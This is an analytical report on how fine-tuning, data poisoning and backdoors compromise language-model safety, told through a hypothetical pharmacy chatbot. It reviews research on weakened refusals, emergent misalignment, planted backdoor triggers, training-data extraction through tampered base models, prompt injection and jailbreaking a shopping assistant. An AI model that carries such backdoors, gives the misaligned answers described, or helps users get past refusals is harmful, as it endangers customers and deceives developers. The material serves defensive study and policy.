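A careless developer has a lawful purpose but fine-tunes a model in a way that makes it less safe. The honest pharmacy chain could easily become one if it uploads 500 friendly, accurate answers about medicines, gets the short, plain replies it wanted, and doesn't notice that the chatbot has also become more willing to explain how to forge a prescription. The word "careless" is sometimes unfair, because some of these developers took all the care anyone could have expected.

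In these cases, training creates a weakness that affects other people later, though nobody attacks the model during training. In their blog post, Pelrine and colleagues describe Bob, who fine-tunes GPT-4 on innocent data for a harmless application. Alice, a drug smuggler who had no part in the training, discovers that Bob's model will help her plan a trip. The same weakness can also hurt users who have no bad intentions. For example, a customer in despair might ask the pharmacy's chatbot about an overdose and get a direct answer, when the base model would have urged them to seek help.

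### The first measurements

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the experiments that Stanford HAI later summarised for policymakers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on their own machines. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

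The experiments used three kinds of training data. The first was openly harmful. The second was a set of ten examples with no harmful content, which taught the model a new identity built around obedience. The third consisted of public datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly pair everyday instructions with useful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct adds images.

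| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

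The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different standing instruction with each dataset. Only the last three rows describe accidents. Their increases are much smaller than those from harmful data, but a developer who assumed the model's refusals were intact would still have been badly wrong. In every test on ordinary data, safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the others, and fraud is a concern for a pharmacy.

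Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples also generally did more damage to Llama-2's safety, so a developer could make a model less safe through a setting that seemed unrelated to safety. OpenAI's customers were less responsible for this kind of damage, because at the time its service let them choose only the number of passes over the file.

Qi and colleagues also tried to remedy this by adding examples of refusals to the training file. With 500 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. Using 1,000 brought no further improvement, and the rate stayed well above its original 5.5%.

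GPT-4 was harder to damage by accident. Pelrine and colleagues' most compliant model, with the 81% rate, had gone through two successive rounds of training on harmless material. After a single round on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, the rate was only 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for the original model, so an honest developer using a file like that would probably have done little harm. But the rate reached 71.2% after training on just 100 examples whose answers carried the label "safe". A conscientious pharmacy could produce a similar dataset by collecting its staff's most tactful replies to awkward questions.

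### Whether newer models resist better

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council repeated the test with Alpaca and Dolly in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, became substantially more likely to carry out harmful requests in every case. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service, became less likely to do so. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added safeguards, and the fine-tuning job's log did include a reference to a safety evaluation. They could not tell whether the safeguards acted during training or later, when the model answered questions.

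Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage. The harm seems to come more from what is new in the training file than from the mechanics of training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations from the literature: safety training may depend on a small share of the model's parameters, and a model may easily revert towards the behaviour it learned in its far larger original training.

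*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the result closest to the pharmacy's situation. After ordinary fine-tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 62% to 67% of the harmful requests in three standard tests. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions had almost the same effect, so the medical subject matter gave no protection. But medical training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with the models they were built from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

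*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, but that the risk grew when training taught a model to answer harmless questions it had at first refused. The pharmacy might want this kind of training if its base model refused legitimate questions about maximum doses. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound, which would matter if the chain put its chatbot on the telephone.

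The effect therefore persists in open-weight models, which can still lose a good deal of their safety. It seems to have shrunk where a provider controls the training and adds its own safeguards, but the evidence for that is one experiment on one OpenAI model. The studies used different tests, so we can't compare their percentages to measure how much has changed since 2023. More developers may end up without the safeguards that apparently protected GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI is closing its service and the market is moving towards open-weight models.

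### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusals only matter if someone makes a harmful request. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a failure they called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on flawed examples in one narrow area also behaves badly in unrelated ones, even without such a request. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the two problems as related but distinct.

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. Each answer contained insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

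How often this happened depended heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the widely quoted 20% rate came from eight questions the original team had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Researchers at OpenAI found that training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated wrong answers to questions about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. All the copies became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd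 ones, and a human checker is more likely to miss them.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, ran the insecure-code experiment on four large models, with secure code as a control. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour. They come from the eight hand-picked questions, so they probably overstate how badly the models would behave in general.

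| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Smaller models often don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on code and found it in both training runs for only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two runs. But when the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 scored worse on their test of general behaviour. Some of this decline is unsurprising because the test includes questions about harm and safety, but the results on code still offer little reassurance to a pharmacy fine-tuning a model.

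#### Why it happens

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can make it behave badly in other ways too. The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. Making the model more like a villain raises the probability of the bad advice, which lowers the loss, but it also brings out the villain's other habits.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea by breaking GPT-4o's internal activity into patterns and looking for those that grew stronger after the bad training. One of these patterns was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. Training on bad advice also misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing the habit of refusing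 can't be the whole explanation.

Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four open-weight models and linked them to web documents about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking the relevant part of a model's internal activity during training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size left it at 27.5%. Costa and Vicente think the model also becomes worse at keeping its characters distinct and consistent. It is still unclear why such narrow training has such broad effects.

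#### Remedies

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the insecure-code task before they became misaligned. Stopping the training early avoided the problem while keeping an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. OpenAI's service did not provide the intermediate versions needed for this, so they trained GPT-4o in much smaller steps, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment. Early stopping worked much less well for medical advice, where broader misalignment appeared well before the model had mastered the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no strong run that behaved better overall while fitting the training data equally well.

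A developer can also repair a misaligned model after fine-tuning. The OpenAI team needed only about 120 examples of secure code to bring GPT-4o's misalignment close to zero, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Adjusting a model's internal activity while it answers seems less reliable. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate only to 21–24%. Providers can instead try to prevent misalignment during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods, and mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the customer's data worked best overall.

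Some apparent fixes only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result. When 90% of the training file was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when the researchers added an instruction that resembled the coding tasks. Further training on 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove this hidden behaviour.

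Researchers deliberately filled the training files in these experiments with bad answers, and an honest developer's file would rarely be as bad. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment became visible when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong. A pharmacy might reach that level if it trained on years of old emails without removing outdated advice, but it would then be giving customers wrong information about medicines anyway. Most honest developers are more likely to weaken a model's refusals by accident than to cause misalignment.

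### Accident or negligence

Whether the pharmacy had an accident or was negligent depends largely on what it could have known, what a test would have shown and what its provider told it. Judging how much it should have spent on precautions also requires these facts.

#### What the developer could have known

Qi and colleagues published their results in October 2023, so a chain that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that September, a month after OpenAI opened the service, could not have read them. The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing. By January 2024, Stanford HAI's brief had explained the danger in plain language, using the example of a school app whose maker doesn't realise that customisation has removed its safeguards. Even so, Fraser and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that most well-intentioned developers were "likely unaware" of the problem.

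Many developers didn't know they were weakening their models, which partly excuses a small shop with no technical staff. It is less of an excuse for a chain launching a medical chatbot in December 2026, after three years of published warnings, including several about medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* argues that safety tests should be mandatory when developing such models. Emergent misalignment is different, because before 2025 hardly anyone could have predicted that training a model on bad programming examples would make it praise Nazis.

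#### What a test would have shown

A simple test would often have revealed weakened refusals. At the rates Qi and colleagues reported, if the pharmacy chain had put 50 harmful requests to GPT-3.5, it would have received about 3 seriously harmful answers before training on a file like Alpaca and about 16 after. The chain could have run this test in an afternoon. Comparing the two models only on questions held back from its own file would not have revealed the change, because a file of ordinary questions about medicines contains no harmful requests.

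Passing a safety test is weaker evidence than failing one. Pelrine and colleagues' most compliant model seldom gave the worst kind of answer to plainly worded requests, so a pharmacy that tested only plain wording might have approved it. Results also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data several times, changing only the random starting point, the share of harmful requests it carried out ranged from 73% to 82% in the most extreme case. A small difference between two tests may therefore be due to chance, and a pharmacy that retrains its chatbot every month needs to test each new version.

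The test questions also have to suit the product. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that four off-the-shelf models tended to accept dangerous requests specific to healthcare even before the researchers trained them further. The pharmacy should therefore have a pharmacist write some of the questions, for instance about forging prescriptions or hiding an addiction from a doctor.

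Safety testing can even get an honest developer's account flagged. While Fraser and colleagues were testing their GPT-4o-mini models, OpenAI warned them by email that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of questions in the safety test. They dropped those questions and continued testing. A pharmacy that got the same warning might stop testing.

#### Whether the provider warned it

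Stanford HAI recommended in 2024 that providers tell customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. If the provider gave a clear warning at upload, the pharmacy would have little excuse for not testing. If the provider knew of the risk and didn't disclose it, the provider would be largely to blame for the pharmacy's ignorance. A warning deep in a technical manual falls between these two cases, since the programmer who reads it may not be the person who chooses the training examples.

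A warning is also less useful if the customer can't act on it. A Stanford HAI brief found that most companies kept their safety measures private, so a developer who discovered the damage could not simply apply the same measures again. It called on providers to share them.

#### Three versions of the pharmacy

Suppose three pharmacy chains launch equally unsafe chatbots. The first trained its model in September 2023, with no warning from its provider, and checked only that the answers about medicines were correct. Its failure looks like an accident. The second did the same in December 2026 despite a clear warning, which looks like negligence. The third, also in 2026, tested harmful requests in several wordings, found a problem, added refusals to its training file and tested again, but missed a flaw that appears only in conversations resembling a few bad examples in its old emails. Its failure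 is closer to an accident because it did most of what anyone could reasonably ask, although a pharmacist who read the emails more carefully might have prevented it.

If the last chain had seen its first test results and launched the chatbot anyway, it would have been worse than careless. It would have knowingly put its customers at risk, even though it would not have wanted anyone to be harmed.

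## Outsiders who tamper with the training data or the base model

Data poisoning, in the strict sense, is an attack by an outsider, such as the contractor who secretly adds mentions of a herbal supplement to the pharmacy chain's training file. The attack harms the honest developer first and end users second.

An outsider may also poison the base model during its original training, known as pretraining, by planting text on the web. The model's maker is then a victim too, and every developer who fine-tunes the model inherits the flaw. The chain could read every line of its own training file without finding the problem.

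### Where bad data gets in

An attacker needs very different access for each route into the data.

| Entry point | What the attacker must be able to do | What remains outside the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Write on a public page, for instance in a comment section | Whether anyone collects the page and keeps the text |
| Public datasets | Publish a dataset, contribute to one, or take over a source that one relies on | Who uses the dataset, and for what |
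| Paid labellers and writers | Get hired, or bribe somebody who already works on the data | The base model and the training settings |
| Text generated by another model | Control that model or its instructions | How much of the text the developer keeps |
| A breached data store | Change the stored files, which takes more than permission to read them | Whether the developer compares them with a clean copy |

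The web demands the least access and gives the attacker the least control. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in comment sections would end up in training data. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many model makers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with planted text and ran the result through the cleaning steps behind an existing training set, Dolma 3. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that planted text reaches the training data from a random page:

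0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is small but not negligible, since Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate depends on one public crawl and one cleaning procedure, and it would be lower if sites blocked automated posting. Text in online advertisements almost never ended up in the data, because the crawler does not capture it.

Graf and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could tamper with public datasets by editing Wikipedia or by buying expired web addresses that a dataset still listed as sources.

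Data that a developer scrapes itself may be easier to poison than a giant crawl. If the pharmacy chain collects questions and answers from three health forums, the supplement maker has to post only on those three. The chain also probably filters the text less thoroughly than a large AI company would. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes a similar point about hospitals and banks, whose AI systems often use narrower data and have fewer security checks than the big commercial chatbots.

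Paid labellers have much more control. Whatever the contractor writes goes into the file unless somebody at the chain removes it. If the chain trains on pairs of good and bad answers, he doesn't have to write anything, because he can mark the worse answer as the better one.

A developer who trains on text generated by another model depends on whoever controls that model. The chain may not know it is in this position, because a contractor short of time might have a chatbot write the pairs and sell them as a pharmacist's work.

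A thief who breaks into the chain's data store with read-only access may steal patients' emails but can't poison the training data. If he can also change the files, he has the best position of all, because he can alter the examples after the pharmacist approves them and before the chain uploads them. End users can also plant examples by talking to a chatbot whose conversations the developer reuses for training.

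### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make a model generally worse. A rival chain might want the chatbot to be so unreliable that customers give up on it. What matters for this aim is the share of the data that is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with varying amounts of corruption and compared each with a matching model trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

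Δ(ε) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C·εᵃ

Here ε is the share of corrupted data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Under fairly general assumptions, Halder and colleagues prove that a should be 2, so halving the share of bad data would cut the damage to a quarter. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length. Still, under any law of this form, a few hundred bad documents among billions of good ones do almost no general damage. An attacker who does enough damage to matter will probably be noticed, because the model will do worse on the developer's ordinary quality tests.

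Other attackers want to change a model's answers on one subject, as the supplement maker does. Graf and colleagues tested this with planted opinions about pairs of competitors, including the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary training to follow instructions, with no planted text, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points, but the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

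The contractor doesn't face this obstacle, because his examples enter during the developer's own fine-tuning, and often no later training follows to weaken their effect. He might need few examples, since 30 hostile ones turned the political chatbot against Hillary Clinton.

A third aim is to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue appears. The cue can be a rare word, but Li and colleagues also list long passages, themes, cues that carry over between languages, and patterns in the numbers that represent the text inside the model. A contractor might train the pharmacy's chatbot to refuse to help with forged prescriptions unless the request contains a phrase he has sold to a gang. The chain's staff would not find the backdoor in a safety test, because none of them know the phrase.

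### How many documents a backdoor takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models quite safe, because they are trained on so much text. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

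The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through this text to train the model to produce gibberish after a certain cue. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. They counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the cue as a success, and the rise by the end of training was over 200.

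Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. A 0.1% share would have been 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

#### Why count and share differ

The share is the number of planted examples divided by the total, so 250 examples are 2.5% of a set of 10,000 but 0.025% of a set of a million. The table compares an attacker who needs 250 examples regardless of dataset size with one who needs a 1% share. The last column gives the chance that a random check of 200 examples includes at least one of the 250.

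| Total examples | Share made up by 250 planted examples | Planted examples needed for a 1% share | Chance that a check of 200 includes one of the 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 100 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1,000 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 | 5% |

Adding clean data would be a defence if attacks required a fixed share of the training data, because the attacker would have to plant more examples as the dataset grew. But if they require a fixed number of examples, adding clean data doesn't weaken the attack and makes the planted examples harder to find. Using more sources also gives an attacker more places to plant them.

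#### The fine-tuning experiments

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the pharmacy's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a cue appeared. The number of planted examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the whole file grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the cue, the models went on refusing. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

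S ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

S is the success rate, n is the total number of examples and k is the number of planted ones. As k grows, the exponent quickly approaches zero, after which n hardly matters. By this formula, when the total rises from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker needs only three or four more planted examples to reach any given success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact constants mean little.

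They also used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that made the model answer in German. Between 50 and 90 planted examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended more on the step size in training, ranging from 20 for the largest steps to 90 for the smallest in a file of 1,000 examples. A backdoor that switched off refusals took more examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama.

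A single contractor could supply this many bad examples. The pharmacy chain bought a few hundred pairs, and 50 bad ones would be easy to fit in. But the chain's file is small enough to check. If 50 of its 500 examples were bad, a random check of 20 would include at least one about 88% of the time, although the pharmacist would still have to recognise it. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that there is less research on how practical this is than on planting text on the web.

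#### What the study leaves open

The backdoors were simple: they made models produce gibberish or switch to German, which is easy to measure but which few criminals would want. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Some press coverage left out this caution. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* said that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a model "of any size", although the largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters and some models that developers can now fine-tune have a trillion.

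The pretrained models also didn't go through the full safety training that a commercial model receives. When Souly and colleagues gave a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought it close to zero in a smaller open model. These results are encouraging for model makers, who always train further after pretraining, but less so for the pharmacy, which has no reason to correct a fault it hasn't noticed.

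Anthropic also argued that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the data, rather than writing enough of them. In the study of web comments, Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker who wanted 250 planted documents in a pretraining set would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages. Automated posting makes that feasible, but it is far more work than writing 250 documents.

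### More harmful backdoors

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included researchers from Anthropic, tested a more dangerous backdoor a year later. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as agents, which carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Each model was pretrained on the planted documents and then went through several further stages of clean training.

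With 250 planted documents, the attack never succeeded in any of the models tested. With 2,500, the largest model ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of the test requests. The researchers tried each request 32 times and counted it if the attack worked at least once, which overstates how often a single attempt works. The attack became powerful only when planted text made up 0.1% of the data, roughly half a million documents. The largest model then ran the command on 92.7% of the requests when the cue was an ordinary file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. In single attempts with the file path, it ran the command about half the time.

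Comparing the two studies by number of documents is a little unfair, because the later team's documents averaged about 200 tokens, against about 1,680 in the earlier study. This means 2,500 of the short documents contain about as much text as 250 of the long ones. Even with that much text, the dangerous backdoor barely worked, while the gibberish backdoor worked reliably. The figure of 250 therefore seems to apply to easy behaviour, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a general threshold.

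It is less clear whether the required number stays constant for the harder behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare cue, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

The later results are more worrying in other respects. With a poisoned share of 0.1% and the file path as the cue, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who fine-tuned one would probably not notice the backdoor until the cue appeared.

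### Training data that looks harmless

A pharmacist who reads the contractor's work can catch a false statement about insulin, but reading is less useful if harmless-looking data can change a model too. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. Although the data never mentioned cats, the student sometimes picked up the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and answering with cat puns.

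Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small version of Google's Gemma 3.

Unlike a fondness for cats, a preference for one brand of sleeping pill would do harm in a pharmacy. Suppose the contractor gives a model that preference and has it write the answers about storing insulin. If the preference passed to the chain's chatbot in the same way, the pharmacist could check every answer, find them all accurate and approve a file that still biased the chatbot. She would find no bad example because the bias would lie in slight statistical patterns across the whole file. To rule this out, the chain would have to know which model wrote the text and under what instructions.

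How often this would work in practice is uncertain. The student inherited the trait only some of the time, and numbers are very different from medical advice. The cause is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular method of training an adapter. Even if that is right, customers of fine-tuning services could still be affected, since many of these services train adapters. Souly and colleagues thought it very likely that OpenAI's service did.

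### When the supplier of the base model is the attacker

The maker of an open-weight model can also tamper with the model itself, for example to steal a developer's data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that a maker can prepare a model so that it later reveals the questions on which a developer has fine-tuned it. The maker only has to chat with the finished product, as any end user can, and needs no access to the developer's computers or training file.

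The researchers prepared four models in this way, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on sets of 5,000 examples and then tried to recover the questions. In the most successful realistic test, they recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word. When they assumed the attacker already knew the questions' opening words, they recovered 94.9%. Models that nobody has tampered with can also leak training data. In one comparison of two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers recovered 9.1% of the questions from the ordinary version and 39.6% from the prepared one.

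The prepared models scored about as well as ordinary ones on tests of general ability, so a pharmacy that chose its base model by test scores would have no reason to suspect them. Zhang and colleagues tried several defences, but none worked well without making the model noticeably less useful.

The attack does depend on how the developer trains the model. In the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, only the tokens of the answer count, so the training doesn't directly teach the model to reproduce the question. Some widely used training software counts the question as well, by default:

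L(θ) = − Σₛ log p_θ(xₛ | x₁, …, xₛ₋₁) − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first sum runs over the tokens of the question and the second over those of the answer. Lowering the first sum makes the model better at producing the developer's questions, and the maker's tampering provides a way to extract them. A developer who minimizes only the second sum should therefore be much safer, but a pharmacy that has never heard of the attack has no particular reason to change the default.

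The questions are the sensitive part of the pharmacy's file. How to take an HIV medicine correctly is public knowledge, but a patient's email asking about it may include the patient's name. The pharmacy chain is the first victim, because it loses data it had a duty to protect. The patients are the second, including some who have never used the chatbot.

The danger is mainly to developers who want to keep their data from the model's maker. A customer of OpenAI's service already gives OpenAI the whole file, so OpenAI would gain nothing from a hidden way to extract it. But a chain that trains an open-weight model on its own computers, or through a cloud company such as Crusoe, does not give its data to the model's maker, who could therefore gain from a hidden way to extract it. Even an honest cloud company may run the training on a model that somebody else has tampered with.

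### Real attempts and confirmed cases

The attacks described so far took place in laboratories or simulations, and there is less evidence about real attackers. ExecutiveGov describes a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts. According to the study, the network made a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cited sites connected with the network.

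The network is a real attacker trying to change models' answers on particular subjects. But the citations don't prove that it changed any model's training, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and may have found the cited pages that way. To confirm poisoning, investigators would have to show that a model repeats the propaganda without searching, and does so because of the planted pages.

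TechRadar describes a different group, activists who want to feed AI models misleading or corrupted material in protest against the companies that build them. Some artists use a tool called Nightshade to subtly alter their pictures before posting them, so that AI systems learn less from the images. The activists' motive doesn't establish that they have damaged a model. Some want to make ChatGPT worse in general, but small amounts of bad data are least effective for that aim, and the companies filter their data before training.

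Reports on poisoning sometimes include prompt injection, an attack that works through what a model reads while it is in use. ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which researchers hid instructions in material that ChatGPT processed, and the chatbot then leaked personal data from a Google Drive account. Nobody had changed the model's training, so a developer could not stop this kind of attack by cleaning up the training data.

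Confirming a case of poisoning in a product like the pharmacy's would be difficult. Somebody would have to find the planted examples, establish who put them there and show that they changed the model's behaviour. A backdoor has no visible effect until its cue appears, and a chatbot that praises a useless supplement may seem to have simply made a mistake. The chain might correct the answer and retrain the model without ever learning that somebody had paid to plant the praise. Any count of confirmed cases is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

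## End users as attackers, as victims and as sources of training data

The contractor and the maker of a doctored base model act before the pharmacy's chatbot opens to the public. End users are the people who then use it through the chat window, whatever their intent. A woman asking about a missed tablet, a man who wants to forge a prescription and a bored teenager trying to make the chatbot swear all have the same access.

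Even an attempt to get past a refusal is weak evidence of what a user wants. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a week. About 28% said they had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give. Roughly equal numbers did so out of curiosity about its limits, for entertainment, and to get particular information. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent question. The data are self-reported and date from the summer of 2024, so the current share may be different.

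### The opportunist

Suppose the chain's friendly training file has weakened the chatbot's refusals. A customer jokes about forging a prescription, gets a serious answer, and comes back the next day to ask in earnest. He is an opportunist who uses a weakness he didn't cause. The victims are the doctor whose signature he forges, the pharmacist who accepts the forgery, and the chain, whose chatbot helped him.

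The user could have asked the base model through its maker's own chat service, but he would have had to get past its refusals himself. With the pharmacy chain's customised model he only has to ask, so the attack takes no skill. Going through the chain also hides him from the provider, which receives his question under the chain's account and can't tell him from the chain's other customers. As with a stolen key, suspending the account would also cut off the chain's honest customers. The weakness lasts until the chain acts, because improving the base model doesn't repair the customised model that the chain already runs.

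The pharmacy's chatbot may be less useful to him in other ways. The chain may have limited the length of its answers or told it to discuss only medicines. But the chain may also have connected it to a stock database or to customers' accounts, which the base model can't reach.

Opportunists can also exploit products that fine-tuning hasn't weakened. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that users got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to drop its role, which gave them free use of Claude, the Anthropic model behind it. In one test, Rufus refused to help find an item of clothing and then listed places to buy dangerous chemicals. People who only want free help with programming mainly harm the company that pays for the computing. But some of the best-known stories of this sort are false. A source told Fast Company that McDonald's had found no evidence of its chatbot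 writing code for customers, and Chipotle called a similar post about its own chatbot a fake.

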